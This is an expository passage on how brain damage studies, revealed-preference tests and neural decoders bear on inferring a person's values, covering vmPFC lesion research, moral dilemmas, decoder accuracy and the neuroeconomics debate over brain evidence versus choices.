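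Henri-Bhargava, Simioni and Fellows (2012), in *Ventromedial frontal lobe damage disrupts the accuracy, but not the speed*, repeated the test with 15 patients with ventromedial damage, eight with other frontal damage and 23 healthy people. Participants chose between two items from the same category: fruits, vegetables, colours, landscapes or puppies. Each category had 12 items, which make 66 pairs. The experimenters ranked the items by how often each participant chose them, and counted an error whenever the participant chose a lower-ranked item over a higher-ranked one.

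The patients with ventromedial damage made more errors on the preference questions than either of the other groups. The three groups did not differ reliably on control questions about which of two men looked older, which of two lines was longer and which of two patches was closer to pure blue. Patients with ventromedial damage averaged three more errors per category on preferences than on perception, against 1.5 for the other patients and 1.1 for the healthy participants. Like everyone else, they took longer when two items were close in rank, but they decided as quickly as the other groups, so EVR's hours of indecision about restaurants are not typical.

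Henri-Bhargava and colleagues suggest that the region may link particular values to particular options. If so, a patient with damage there still has the full set of values but sometimes attaches the wrong one to an option.

### The consistency axiom

Economists have a more general test of whether someone's choices could come from a fixed set of values. One bundle of goods is revealed preferred to another if the person chose it when she could have afforded the other. The generalised axiom of revealed preference requires that if X is revealed preferred to Y, either directly or through a chain of other bundles, she never chooses Y when X would have cost less.

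Suppose a woman has 10 to spend on juice and chocolate on each of two days, and the prices change overnight.

| | Price of juice | Price of chocolate | She buys | Cost of the other day's bundle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saturday | 1 | 2 | 2 juices, 4 chocolates | 8 |
| Sunday | 2 | 1 | 4 juices, 2 chocolates | 8 |

On Saturday she could have had Sunday's bundle and 2 left over for more of something, so she must have valued Saturday's bundle more. On Sunday she could have had Saturday's bundle and 2 left over, so she must have valued Sunday's more. No fixed scale of value on which more is better can explain both purchases. Had she bought two juices and six chocolates on Sunday, there would be no contradiction, because that bundle would have cost 14 on Saturday, which was more than she had. The axiom assumes nothing about how much anyone should like chocolate. Some scale of value explains a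 person's choices if and only if those choices obey the axiom.

In *Ventromedial Frontal Lobe Damage Disrupts Value Maximization in Humans*, Camille, Griffiths and colleagues (2011) gave a test of this kind to a small group of patients, using real food as the goods. Patients with ventromedial damage were more likely than other people to violate the axiom. Camille and colleagues conclude that the region plays a critical role in choosing what one values most.

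The woman in the example might break the axiom for two reasons. She might follow a fixed rule that has nothing to do with how much she likes juice and chocolate, such as buying mostly whichever is more expensive. Or she might have preferred chocolate on Saturday and juice on Sunday. Either could break the axiom, because it requires all her choices to fit a single, unchanging scale of value.

### Unstable but transitive

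Yu, Dana and Kable (2022) separated the two possibilities in *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences* by having people make the same choices many times. They tested 13 patients with ventromedial damage, ten with other frontal damage and 20 healthy people. In each of three categories (artworks, chocolate bars and gambles), participants chose between all ten pairs of five items, 15 times per pair.

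Yu and colleagues assumed that a person with variable but orderly preferences has a collection of rankings, each of them consistent, and chooses by one of them on each occasion. This puts a limit on her choices. Suppose she ranks A above B on 80 occasions in 100 and B above C on 80. At least 60 occasions must then have both, and on those she also ranks A above C. In general,

P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1

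If she chose A over C only 30 per cent of the time, the left side would be 0.8 + 0.8 − 0.3 = 1.3, and no mixture of consistent rankings could explain her choices.

No patient with ventromedial damage significantly broke this rule in any category, across 39 tests in total. One of the other frontal patients did so once in 30 tests, and the healthy participants did so five times in 60. The rule is strict, because only about 5 per cent of all possible sets of ten percentages obey it. But someone who tossed a coin every time would also pass, since 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 is well below 1. The patients were not choosing this way. Yu and colleagues list the percentages for four patients who contradicted themselves unusually often, and three of them still chose the same way all 15 times on some pairs.

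The patients with vmPFC damage made more variable choices, however. Yu and colleagues fitted a model in which evidence for one option builds up, with random noise, until it reaches a threshold. The estimated noise was 0.12 in the patients with vmPFC damage, 0.09 in healthy people and 0.07 in the other frontal patients, and no other part of the model differed between the groups. In a separate set of pairs shown only once, the patients with vmPFC damage made cyclical choices 9.93 per cent of the time, compared with 5.71 per cent for healthy people. The rate for the other frontal patients was 9.09 per cent, so the increase in cyclical choices is not specific to vmPFC damage.

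This is good evidence that the patients still have values, but noisy ones. The source of the noise is less clear. Yu and colleagues suggest that the vmPFC may help to compute value, so that without it the brain computes a slightly different value each time. They also suggest that it may help people return to the same ranking, for instance by remembering what they chose before. If so, the patients would have lost something that keeps their preferences stable, and healthy people's consistency would depend partly on memory.

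### Delay and combinations of features

Some studies, including one by Jan Peters and Mark D'Esposito in 2016, found that damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex makes people discount future rewards more steeply. Others, including an earlier one by Fellows and Farah, found no such effect. Messimeris and colleagues suggest that variability in patients' choices may be part of the reason. If one patient's discount rate, k, varied between 1/60 and 1/15, $40 in 30 days would be worth twice as much to him at some times as at others, and a short experiment might make him look patient or impatient depending on when it was run.

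Damage to the region may also change how people combine the features of an object. Patients weighted features differently from other people when choosing between artworks, but not when choosing between houses. Pelletier and Fellows (2019), in *A Critical Role for Human Ventromedial Frontal Lobe in Value Comparison*, tested 12 patients with artificial objects that had several features. Their results suggest that patients have more trouble when an object's value depends on a particular combination of features than when each feature adds to the value separately. For example, someone may prefer jam to mustard on toast but mustard to jam on ham, and giving jam and mustard one fixed score each cannot represent both preferences.

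If this is right, the damage would affect some of the things people care about more than others. A patient could want money or sweetness as much as before but lose his feeling for what makes a particular house a home.

### Moral dilemmas

Koenigs, Young and colleagues (2007), in *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements*, studied six patients with ventromedial damage on both sides of the brain. All six had weak bodily responses to disturbing pictures, and interviews and reports from relatives indicated that they felt much less empathy, embarrassment and guilt than before the damage. Their general intelligence was mostly normal. The researchers compared the patients' answers to 50 written scenarios with those of 12 healthy people and 12 patients with brain damage elsewhere.

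Twenty-one scenarios involved a directly and emotionally repugnant act. In eight of these, such as abandoning one's baby to avoid the burden of caring for it, the comparison groups agreed almost without exception, and all six patients rejected every act. In the other 13, the act would bring about a greater benefit, as when smothering one's baby would save a number of people. The odds that a patient would approve of these acts were 4.7 times those of a healthy person. If healthy people had approved in 20 per cent of cases, for example, the patients would have approved in about 54 per cent. The patients' judgements did not differ reliably from the comparison groups' on scenarios without a repugnant personal act, such as diverting a runaway boxcar from five people towards one.

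Koenigs and colleagues propose that the patients no longer feel the aversion that would normally count against the act, and rely instead on explicit rules they still know. Those rules condemn abandoning a baby, and when the rules conflict, the patients tend to follow the one about saving more lives.

Researchers have broadly confirmed the shift, but they disagree about when it occurs. *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex*, another review, reports that patients differ from other people only when the patients themselves would cause serious bodily harm. Messimeris and colleagues cite later work in which patients favoured the greater number whether the harm was direct or not. Both reviews report that patients judge other people's acts more by their results than by their intentions, so a failed poisoning may seem less bad to them than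 to other people.

People who agree on the odds ratio could still disagree about whether the damage has changed what these patients value. Most people would say that someone who no longer recoils from smothering a child has lost a value. A strict utilitarian might say that the patient always cared about saving lives and has lost a squeamishness that got in the way.

Experiments with money also give mixed results. In the dictator game, in which one person divides a sum with a stranger, patients gave away less than other people, even when the stranger was suffering. When an investor entrusted them with money that then tripled, they returned less of it. But in one study they were more likely than other people to contribute to a common pot. In the ultimatum game, rejecting an offer leaves both players with nothing. Some experiments found that patients rejected unfair offers more often than other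 people, one found this only when the money was to come later, and another found that patients accepted unfair offers more readily. The smaller gifts and repayments suggest less concern for others, but the results as a whole do not show a simple loss of moral values.

### Judging without motivation

Philosophers disagree about whether a person can sincerely think that she ought to do something and feel no motivation to do it. Motivational internalists say that she cannot. On their view, a man who says he ought to visit his sick father but feels no motivation to go does not really think that he ought to. Externalists hold that motivation comes from something besides the judgement, such as a desire to do what is right, and that a person can make the judgement without being motivated.

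The philosopher Adina Roskies used patients with ventromedial damage to argue against internalism. These patients understand moral language and make the same moral judgements as other people, but those judgements do not motivate them in the usual way. If their judgements are sincere and the motivation is missing, internalism is false.

One reply is that the judgements are second-hand. When a patient calls lying wrong, he may be reporting what people call wrong, as an atheist can report what counts as a sin. Koenigs and colleagues' proposal that patients fall back on explicit rules gives this reply some support. But people can accept a rule without feeling much about it, as most people who think tax evasion is wrong do. The reply is also harder to defend for someone injured as an adult. He presumably meant what he said about lying the day before his injury, uses the words in the same way now,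 and would be surprised to learn that he no longer means them. The reply is stronger for people injured in early childhood, who tend to have more severe deficits and may never have learned what moral judgement is like for others.

Another reply is that the patients' motivation is weaker but not absent. An internalist needs only a little motivation to accompany each judgement, and other desires may outweigh it. The money games fit this reply, because patients gave less but did not refuse to give. A task in which people moved their eyes faster for larger rewards also fits. Damage to the vmPFC moderately reduced this effect, but damage to a deeper circuit that includes the ventral striatum abolished it. However, that task involved effort for reward, not morality, and a faint moral motive that always loses to other desires would be very hard to detect. If internalists can always appeal to such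 a motive, patients of this kind can neither refute nor support their view.

The experiments on moral dilemmas weaken Roskies's premise that the patients judge as other people do, except in the easy cases, where the six patients agreed with everyone else. She can still make a narrower argument from those cases, but it needs direct evidence of motivation, and most moral tests use only imaginary situations. The dispute determines how much an observer can learn about a person's values from his moral opinions. If EVR says that cheating is wrong but would cheat without a qualm, an externalist can say that he has kept his moral beliefs and lost his concern for honesty. An internalist must either deny that he has the belief or look for some trace of the concern.

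### Variation between patients

Patients grouped together as having "vmPFC damage" differ in the cause and location of their damage. Of the 13 patients in Yu and colleagues' study, five had suffered a burst or bleeding blood vessel, two had suffered a stroke, and six had had a tumour removed. Tumours of the membranes above the eye sockets tend to affect the front of the region on both sides, while damage from blood vessels often lies further back and on one side. Tumours also grow slowly, which gives the brain time to reorganise around them. Most studies include about ten patients or fewer.

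Damage to both sides of the vmPFC is rare, and when only one side is damaged, the other may compensate. In the study by Henri-Bhargava and colleagues, patients with damage on both sides averaged 40 errors on preferences, compared with about 24 for those with damage on one side. With only five people in each group, the difference was not statistically reliable. When a study finds that patients choose normally, it may therefore be because the vmPFC is unnecessary for those choices, or because the patients had enough of it left.

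Larger groups and more patients with damage elsewhere would help with this. But even if a thousand people had damage confined to this region, studying them would show only what they could no longer do without it, just as removing a transistor showed which games would no longer start.

### The same deficit under two labels

In the terms of the formal model, each of these findings can count as a change in the reward function or in the planner.

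| What the patients do | As a change in values | As a change in planning |
|---|---|---|
| Keep choosing a food they are tired of | They still want it, though they enjoy it less | They no longer want it but choose from past experience |
| Choose differently when the same offer returns | Their tastes fluctuate | Their tastes are steady but they compare badly |
| Approve of killing one person to save several | They care less about not doing harm themselves | They have lost an emotional reaction that distorted their judgement |
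| Give less money to strangers | They care less about strangers | They care as much but fail to imagine what the money would mean |

A calculation illustrates the row about repeated offers. Suppose a patient values tea at 6 and coffee at 5, and chooses whichever seems better at the moment. If the difference varies randomly with a standard deviation of 1, he takes tea about 84 per cent of the time, and if the standard deviation is 2, about 69 per cent. These percentages are the same whether the variation comes from changes in how much he wants tea or from errors in comparing the two drinks.

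Further experiments can narrow down the possible descriptions of a patient. If a patient's tastes drifted slowly, two choices made a minute apart should agree more often than two made a week apart. Ratings, bodily responses and reaction times add more constraints. Together they make some descriptions much more natural than others to observers who already take a steady rating as a sign of what someone wants and an erratic choice as a sign of error.

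Phineas Gage was a railway worker who survived an iron bar going through the front of his head in 1848. His doctor reported that Gage would not take $1,000 for a few pebbles from a river bed, and concluded that Gage could no longer estimate money accurately. The refusal could also mean that Gage had become very fond of the pebbles, which the doctor did not consider.

Damage to the prefrontal cortex can make choices look better. In *Reduced decision bias and more rational decision making*, Manohar, Lockwood and colleagues (2021) studied 17 people with damage to the medial prefrontal cortex on one side and one with vmPFC damage on both. Participants learned which of two options was likelier to win, and then bet money on it. Healthy people let their previous bet influence the next one, which Manohar and colleagues count as a bias, and damage reduced such biases. However, a player who likes to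 keep her stakes steady has a reason to consider her last bet. If she had this damage, it would have removed a preference, and the experimenters would have recorded an improvement.

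## Predicting a person's preferences from brain activity

Studies of brain damage describe what groups of patients have lost, but seldom reveal what one person wants. To learn that, researchers train a decoder, a statistical model that predicts a label, such as a choice, from a person's brain activity. A decoder might predict what the cake-eater would order from a menu she had never seen. Whether that counted as reading her preferences from her brain would depend on which labels the researchers used in training.

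### Building a decoder

Smith, Bernheim and colleagues (2013), in *Neural Activity Reveals Preferences Without Choices*, tried to predict people's choices from brain scans taken while they were not choosing anything. Economists need such a method where they cannot observe choices, for example when estimating what people would pay to protect a coastline. If economists ask them, people tend to overstate the amount and to favour whatever looks virtuous.

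After four hours without food, the participants lay in a scanner and looked at pictures of 100 snacks, three times each. They knew they would have to eat at least three spoonfuls of one snack afterwards, but not that they would be choosing between snacks. After the scan, the experimenters asked them to choose between two snacks at a time and used these choices as the labels. For 17 participants, the experimenters divided the 100 snacks into 50 pairs, so that each snack appeared in only one choice.

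The next step was to relate the labels to the scans. The grey matter of one brain filled about 45,000 voxels, the small cubes of tissue that a scanner measures. For each pair, the researchers called one snack the target and subtracted each voxel's response to the other snack from its response to the target. They then fitted the model

P(choose target) = eˢ / (1 + eˢ), where s = g₀ + g₁D₁ + g₂D₂ + …

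D₁ is the difference in the first voxel, D₂ is the difference in the second, and so on. Each g is a weight. Suppose only two voxels mattered, with weights of 2 and −1, and g₀ was 0. If the response to pretzels exceeded the response to raisins by 0.6 in the first voxel and 0.2 in the second, s would be 1.2 − 0.2 = 1, and the model would give pretzels a 73 per cent chance.

The model had 45,000 weights but only 50 choices to fit, so countless sets of weights would fit perfectly by chance. The fitting procedure therefore penalised large weights, which left most voxels with a weight of zero. To test the model only on choices it had not been fitted to, the researchers set two pairs aside, fitted the model to the other 48, predicted the two, and repeated this until they had tested every pair.

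Smith and colleagues also used each snack only once. If pretzels had appeared in several pairs, the model could have learned to recognise a participant's response to pretzels and predict that she would take them, without finding anything that varied with how much she wanted a snack. The researchers noticed this problem only after ten people had seen the same snacks repeatedly, and left those ten out of the analysis. Participants took the snack on the left 53 per cent of the time, so a model that always predicted "left" would have been right more than half the time without any brain data. The researchers therefore picked the targets so that the baseline was exactly 50 per cent.

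### How accurate the predictions are

For just over half of the participants, the model predicted 68.2 per cent of the choices correctly. For the rest it scored below 60 per cent, which was not reliably better than chance. Where the model worked, a rise of 10 percentage points in the predicted chance of choosing a snack corresponded to a rise of about 8 points in the actual frequency. The model predicted the group's average valuation of a new snack more accurately than individual valuations, and a model fitted to one group had moderate success with another.

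Levy, Lazzaro and colleagues (2011), in *Choice from Non-Choice*, used a simpler method. They first gave participants lotteries to accept or refuse, to locate the parts of each person's striatum and medial prefrontal cortex that responded to value. They then showed participants 20 goods, such as DVDs and stationery, and predicted that each person would later choose whichever good in a pair had produced the stronger response in those areas. Anita Tusche and colleagues (2010) showed people pictures of cars, distracted some of them with another visual task, and predicted which cars they would later say they were willing to buy. Van der Laan, De Ridder and colleagues (2012), in *Appearance Matters*, predicted choices between food packages.

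| Experiment | What the decoder predicted | Correct predictions (chance is 50 per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Levy and colleagues | Later choices between goods | 56 per cent |
| Tusche and colleagues | Stated willingness to buy a car | 75 per cent or more |
| Smith and colleagues | Later choices between new snacks | 61 per cent over all participants |
| Van der Laan and colleagues | Choices between food packages | Up to 61.2 per cent |

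These tests differ in difficulty. Smith and colleagues point out that neither earlier experiment fitted a relationship on one set of goods and then used it to predict choices among a different set, and that participants in the car experiment never bought anything. They also worry that Levy's participants may have looked at all the goods as shoppers would, because they made a real purchase decision every few trials.

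Webb, Levy and colleagues (2019) reanalysed the 2011 data in *Neural Random Utility* to find out why prediction was so hard. Predictions were right 83 per cent of the time for the two goods whose neural responses ranked furthest apart, but with 20 goods each participant has only one such pair. When participants faced the same pair twice, they changed their choice only 9.3 per cent of the time, so their first choice would have predicted their second with 91 per cent accuracy.

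Most of the inaccuracy came from measuring brain activity. Webb and colleagues estimated that the measurement errors were about 4.7 times as large as the random variation in the participants' own valuing and choosing, and accounted for over 95 per cent of the total variance. If two goods differed in value by twice that natural variation, a participant would choose the better one 98 per cent of the time, but a scanner with errors this large would rank them correctly only 66 per cent of the time. If the errors were independent from one viewing to the next, showing each good four times as often would halve the errors and raise the figure to 80 per cent. Part of the error would remain, because researchers may have picked the wrong voxels.

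This kind of noise also makes a brain region look less relevant than it is. When Webb and colleagues corrected for it, the estimated effect of neural activity on choice became about five times as large. But the correction could not restore the lost information, and the brain measurements predicted choices barely as well as price and quality ratings. Combining the two predicted choices better than either alone, so the scans contained some information that the ratings did not.

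Cheaper instruments can also predict choices well. Glaholt describes a pilot study in which an eye-tracking system identified the necktie people would choose with an average accuracy of 81 per cent. But the system recorded their eye movements while they were choosing, when prediction is much easier.

### Recording from neurons in monkeys

Electrodes avoid much of the scanner's noise. In *Using economic value signals from primate prefrontal cortex in neuro-engineering applications*, Rouse, Lupkin and McGinty (2025) asked whether activity in the OFC could drive a brain–machine interface, a device that turns neural signals into actions. Existing interfaces mostly read movement signals, so that a paralysed person can steer a cursor or a robotic arm. An interface that read value signals would act on what its user wanted.

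The data came from two macaques choosing between pictures that stood for one to five drops of juice. Distracting shapes surrounded each picture, so a monkey had to look straight at a picture to identify it. This let the researchers know when the monkey had seen each option. They used 23 sessions, with an average of 27.6 cells and 623 trials in each. For every trial, the decoder received the cells' firing in twelve slices of 50 milliseconds, from just before the monkey looked at the second picture until 400 milliseconds afterwards.

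Rouse and colleagues trained the decoder by reinforcement learning. Each prediction of the monkey's choice scored 1 point if correct and 0 if not, and the algorithm adjusted the decoder to raise its score. The decoder became almost perfect on the training trials but was right only a little over 70 per cent of the time, on average, on new ones. This gap shows why researchers need to hold some trials back for testing. Training on a fifth of a session, about 126 trials, lowered accuracy by less than 10 percentage points, provided the researchers added artificial trials made by slightly altering the real ones. Two standard training methods did about as well.

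When one picture gave at least two drops more than the other, the monkeys almost always chose it, but the decoder still made many mistakes. A sample of 28 cells evidently lacks some of the information that goes into an easy choice.

The trials most interesting for reading values were those where both pictures led to the same amount of juice. The monkeys' choices varied on these trials, and the decoder still predicted them better than chance. Rouse and colleagues conclude that the decoder detected fluctuations in the monkeys' subjective sense of value. If so, it picked up information that nobody could have inferred from the amount of juice.

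If the monkeys tended to take the second picture they looked at, as the monkeys in Padoa-Schioppa's laboratory tended to favour the second juice, a decoder that had learned only this habit would also beat a coin toss. A monkey might also lean towards one option before it sees either. *Predeliberation activity in prefrontal cortex and striatum* (2013) examined monkeys choosing between a smaller reward now and a larger one later. According to an account from Caltech, the California Institute of Technology, researchers could predict the choice from activity that came before the options appeared, but only when the options were close in value. That activity cannot have been a response to what the options were worth. When the options are equal in value, then, a decoder may be tracking a momentary leaning towards one of them rather than a momentary judgement that it is better.

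Rouse and colleagues also simulated an assistant that had to take four actions in sequence to get the monkey the juice it had chosen. The decoder learned to do this better than chance. In another version, it forecast the cells' next responses and used the forecast to predict the choice about 300 milliseconds earlier. This worked only when the decoder also received information about which pictures were on the screen, so much of the gain came from that information rather than from the monkey's brain activity.

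They imagine, for example, a device for someone who wants to lose weight that would detect which activities and foods she likes and plan her exercise and meals around them. The cake-eater might welcome it. But the wearer has already stated her goal, and the device reads from her brain only which ways of reaching it she would enjoy.

### Rewarding honest answers

A weak decoder can be useful if people have a reason to lie. Suppose the residents of an apartment building must decide whether to hire a security guard, and each pays in proportion to how much she says the guard is worth to her. Each resident gains by understating that value, because the guard protects everyone, including those who don't pay. Economists have proved that no set of rules based only on people's reports can always provide the best amount of the shared good while also making honesty each person's best policy whatever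 the others do, covering the cost exactly, and leaving nobody expecting to lose by taking part.

Krajbich (2009), in *Using Neural Measures of Economic Value*, got round this proof by adding brain data. In each of 50 rounds, a participant in a scanner saw what an imaginary shared good was worth to her, either low (up to $2) or high ($8 to $10). If her group obtained the good, she received that value in that round's payoff. She reported her value as low or high. A decoder then classified it from her brain's response to the screen that had shown it, and she paid a higher tax if her report and the decoder disagreed.

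A simplified version shows why the decoder doesn't have to be very accurate. Suppose lying saves someone $1 in tax, the decoder is right 60 per cent of the time, and anyone whose report conflicts with it pays a fine F. An honest person pays the fine 40 per cent of the time and a liar 60 per cent, so a liar pays 0.2F more in fines on average, and honesty is cheaper if the fine is above $5. At 56 per cent accuracy the fine would have to exceed $8.33, and at 50 per cent no fine would work.

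The participants told the truth nearly every time, and the group obtained 93 per cent of the benefit possible if the organisers had known everyone's value. The best possible rules without brain data would have obtained 23 per cent. Yet the decoder was right only 56 per cent of the time, which is hard to distinguish from chance with ten participants and a margin of error of 4 points. The result depended on the participants believing that the decoder worked. They had heard that it was 60 per cent accurate and received no feedback during the task.

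This experiment has the rare advantage that the experimenters knew each person's value without inferring it from her choices, because they assigned it and paid her accordingly. But this also limits what the result shows about preferences, since the decoder may have responded to the number on the screen rather than to how much she cared about the money. In his doctoral thesis, Krajbich proves that any informative signal of value can overcome the old impossibility results, so the argument doesn't require the signal to come from the brain.

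In a Caltech announcement, the economist Antonio Rangel, one of the researchers, imagined scanning a random sample of the people who would use a new highway instead of holding a vote on it. The researchers couldn't show the highway's true worth on a screen, so they would have to train the decoder on something else, such as how much people had paid for other things.

### Forecasting what crowds will do

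Neuroforecasting uses brain scans of a small group to forecast the behaviour of a much larger one. Emily Falk and colleagues reported in 2012 that smokers' medial prefrontal responses to advertisements forecast which campaign would bring the most calls to a quit-smoking helpline, while the smokers' own opinions of the advertisements did not. In 2017 Alexander Genevsky and colleagues scanned people who were deciding whether to support projects on a crowdfunding website. Activity in the nucleus accumbens and in the medial prefrontal cortex both predicted each participant's own choices. Nucleus accumbens activity also forecast which projects were funded online weeks later, while medial prefrontal activity and the participants' choices did not.

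Averaging across people explains part of the success. Suppose each person's brain signal has a correlation of only 0.1 with a project's general appeal, and the rest of the signal is unrelated to anyone else's. The average signal of 30 such people would then have a correlation of 0.48. Averaging reduces the noise, but it also reduces the effect of anything personal, such as one participant's love of board games. The method is therefore better at predicting shared preferences than at identifying what sets one person's values apart.

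The findings suggest that a brain scan can contain information that the same people's choices lack. Genevsky's explanation is that early emotional reactions are more widely shared than the considerations people add before deciding. But the scans still forecast behaviour, in this case that of strangers on the internet, and behaviour can differ from what people value. For example, a cake that activates the nucleus accumbens in 30 volunteers may sell very well to people who later regret buying it.

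### What a decoder learns from its labels

Researchers score a decoder by how often it reproduces the labels. If the labels are the cake-eater's choices, a perfect decoder predicts that she will choose cake in the evening. It has reconstructed her policy, which the observer in Armstrong and Mindermann's argument already has. Raising the decoder's accuracy from 60 per cent to 100 would therefore not help the observer tell whether the evening cake is a mistake.

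Training on different labels would produce a different decoder. If the researchers trained one on the plans she makes at breakfast, it would predict that she prefers fruit. If they trained one on what she says she values, it would predict her stated values, including those she states for approval. All three decoders could accurately predict their own labels from the same brain.

Labels that seem to measure the same thing can even correlate with activity in different parts of the brain. *Single-Dimensional Human Brain Signals for Two-Dimensional Economic Choice Options* reports an experiment with bundles of two milkshakes. Activity in the ventral striatum, midbrain and OFC tracked preferences inferred from choices between bundles, while activity in the vmPFC and dorsal striatum tracked participants' stated bids for the same bundles, although the two methods agreed about what people preferred.

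Biases affect the brain signal as well as the labels. In *How prior preferences determine decision-making frames and biases in the human brain*, people's general preference for one category of goods biased their choices between particular items. For instance, someone who usually prefers jazz to rock might choose a jazz album over a rock album she would like slightly more. Activity in the vmPFC and ventral striatum varied with the general preference two seconds before the items appeared, though this result passed only a lenient statistical test. A decoder trained on that activity would predict her choices better if it included the bias.

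A decoder could still go beyond its labels by predicting choices that a person has no opportunity to make, or cannot express because she is paralysed. These predictions would usefully extend her policy to new situations, but they would not separate what she wants from how well she pursues it.

Training a decoder on one kind of case and testing it on another is more promising. Suppose everyone, including the cake-eater, agrees about what she wants in a hundred simple cases, such as clean water over salt water when she is thirsty. Researchers could train a decoder on those cases and then apply it to her choice between cake and fruit. If it gave fruit the higher value while she reached for the cake, they would have evidence of a conflict that her choice alone does not show. This inference assumes that the agreed cases reveal her values and that the same pattern of activity means the same thing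 in both settings. OFC cells adapt to the range of values on offer, which is one reason to doubt the second assumption.

Researchers could also train a decoder on other people and apply it to the person, as Smith and colleagues did with groups. If the predicted choice differed from her real one, she might have made a mistake, or her brain or tastes might just differ from other people's. Researchers could not tell which without some view about when a person is entitled to differ from others.

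### Reverse inference

An observer without a decoder might look for activity in a region already known to respond to reward. If the cake-eater's striatum responds when she sees her running shoes, he might conclude that she wants to run. The psychologist Russell Poldrack called this step reverse inference and analysed it in 2006. Most imaging experimenters work in the other direction, giving people a reward and finding that a region becomes active. To infer the reward from the activity, the observer also has to know how often the region becomes active for other reasons.

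Bayes' rule gives the answer:

P(reward | active) = P(active | reward) × P(reward) / [P(active | reward) × P(reward) + P(active | no reward) × P(no reward)]

Suppose a region is active in 80 per cent of tasks that involve reward and 40 per cent of tasks that do not. If the observer thought beforehand that a reward process was as likely as not, then

0.8 × 0.5 / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5) = 0.67

If he had given it only a 20 per cent chance, the activity would raise this to

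0.8 × 0.2 / (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8) = 0.33

so it would still be more likely that no reward process was taking place.

Repeating the original experiments would hardly help him. Even if the region were active in every reward task, the 50 per cent prior would only rise to 71 per cent. A more selective region, active in just 10 per cent of other tasks, would help much more, raising the two priors to 89 and 67 per cent.

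According to Webb and colleagues, reviews covering more than 200 datasets link the ventral striatum and medial prefrontal cortex to every method economists have for estimating value. This is strong evidence that these regions respond when people value something, but it doesn't show how often they respond when people don't. Databases that pool published experiments of every kind can help estimate that. One of them, Neurosynth, which Tal Yarkoni and colleagues introduced in 2011, automatically collects the words used and brain locations reported in thousands of articles. In such databases, activity in the ventral striatum is fairly good evidence of reward. Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC) is weaker evidence, because that region is also active in studies of memory, emotion and thinking about oneself, and when people rest in the scanner.

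Databases of published experiments cannot supply the prior, because the share of experiments that use rewards reflects what scientists like to study and is weak evidence of how likely it is that a woman looking at her shoes wants to run. The databases also rely on researchers' own descriptions to determine which experiments are about reward.

A decoder tests reverse inference because researchers can measure how often it is right, though that accuracy applies only to cases like those tested. Smith and colleagues found that their predictions became less accurate when they used only the ventral striatum and vmPFC. They explain that many processes, such as attention and arousal, vary with value, so voxels all over the brain can help predict it. Van der Laan and colleagues also found more activity in the striatum for preferred packages, but their most accurate predictions came from a frontal area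 and a visual one.

If a decoder trained on snacks relies mostly on arousal, it will predict snack preferences well, because hungry people find the ones they want exciting. But a large spider might produce the same arousal, and the decoder would then predict a strong preference for the spider. Using signals from the whole brain improves prediction but makes it harder to argue that the decoder detects wanting.

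### Whether the results repeat

Even a carefully chosen region is of little use if the finding depends on who analyses the scans. Rotem Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues (2020) gave 70 research teams the same dataset from people who accepted or refused gambles with an even chance of winning one sum or losing another. Each team tested the same nine hypotheses, such as whether vmPFC activity rises with the possible gain, and reported yes or no for each.

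No two teams analysed the data in the same way. They differed in how they corrected for head movement, smoothed the images and decided where a region ends, and they reached different conclusions on several hypotheses. Many teams that reached opposite conclusions had produced similar maps of activity, so the disagreement was smaller than it looked. If the cut-off for a positive result is 3.1, a team that measures 3.2 reports an effect and a team that measures 3.0 does not. Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues recommend that researchers publish the full maps, so that others can combine them, and try several methods of analysis on the same data.

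Maxwell Elliott and colleagues (2020) examined whether a person's brain responds in the same way when she returns for another scan. They combined earlier studies and analysed new data from several common tasks, and found that the reliability of activity in single regions was generally poor. Reliability here means the share of the variation in a measurement that comes from lasting differences between people:

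reliability = variance between people / (variance between people + variance between sessions)

A task can produce a dependable result for a group and still have low reliability. Suppose everyone's striatum responds to winning money by about 1 unit, people differ by about 0.1, and each measurement is off by about 0.3. With 25 people, the average response is clear. But reliability is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.09) = 0.1, so someone with a strong response today is nearly as likely as anyone else to have a weak one next month. A scientist could use this task to find where the brain responds to money, but not to identify who cares about money most.

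Philip Kragel and colleagues replied in 2021 that imaging can be highly reliable, depending on what researchers measure. Elliott's team had looked mostly at the average activity of single regions, often in small samples with little scanning per person. Decoders use patterns that combine many voxels, which can be much more stable. Elliott's team also recommended scanning each person for longer.

The criticism applies less directly to preference decoders, which compare goods within one person. They depend on that person's response to cake exceeding their response to fruit on every occasion, and the errors that Webb and colleagues estimated are a reason to doubt this. Finer images may reduce those errors. *Is the whole the sum of its parts?* describes an experiment in which 14 people bid for single items and bundles, then chose between these and money in the scanner. For three of them, the researchers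 used voxels 1.5 millimetres wide instead of 2.5, so each voxel contained less than a quarter as much tissue.

Few experiments have tested a preference decoder over a long period. Smith and colleagues scanned each participant in a single session and recorded their choices straight afterwards. Rouse and colleagues recorded from different neurons each time and had to train a new decoder for every session. Neither study shows whether a decoder trained on a person's brain activity in spring would still predict their choices in autumn or, if it failed, whether the measurement or the person had changed.

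## When brain signals and choices disagree

Suppose a woman eats cake every evening, while a decoder reading her brain signals rates fruit above cake. The decoder was trained on cases where nobody doubts what she wants, and it has passed every test. A helper would have to decide whether to trust the decoder and bring her fruit or trust her choices and bring her cake. Economists have argued for two decades about whether brain evidence could ever outweigh a choice.

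### The case for ignoring the brain

In *The Case for Mindless Economics*, Gul and Pesendorfer (2005) argue that economics concerns what people choose, and that modelling a shopper as maximising utility means only that she chooses as if she did. If a neuroscientist found no such calculation in her brain, the model could still predict what she buys, so the finding would not refute it. An economist writing for Econlib (2006) agreed that some evidence is irrelevant to a theory, as a study of cats is to a theorem about prime numbers, but thought that Gul and Pesendorfer took the point too far.

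Bernheim (2008), in *On the Potential of Neuroeconomics*, sets out the reasoning behind this view in symbols. Let x stand for conditions such as prices and income, ω for everything else that affects a choice, and y for the choice. An economist wants to know f, where

y = f(x, ω)

Neuroscientists look inside f. Brain activity z depends on the conditions, and the choice depends on the conditions and the brain activity:

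z = Z(x, ω)
y = Y(z, x, ω)

If two theories of the brain propose different versions of Z and Y but lead to the same f, they predict the same purchases, and the economist can ignore the difference. If they lead to different versions of f, she can test them by watching what people buy, so in principle she doesn't need a scanner in either case.

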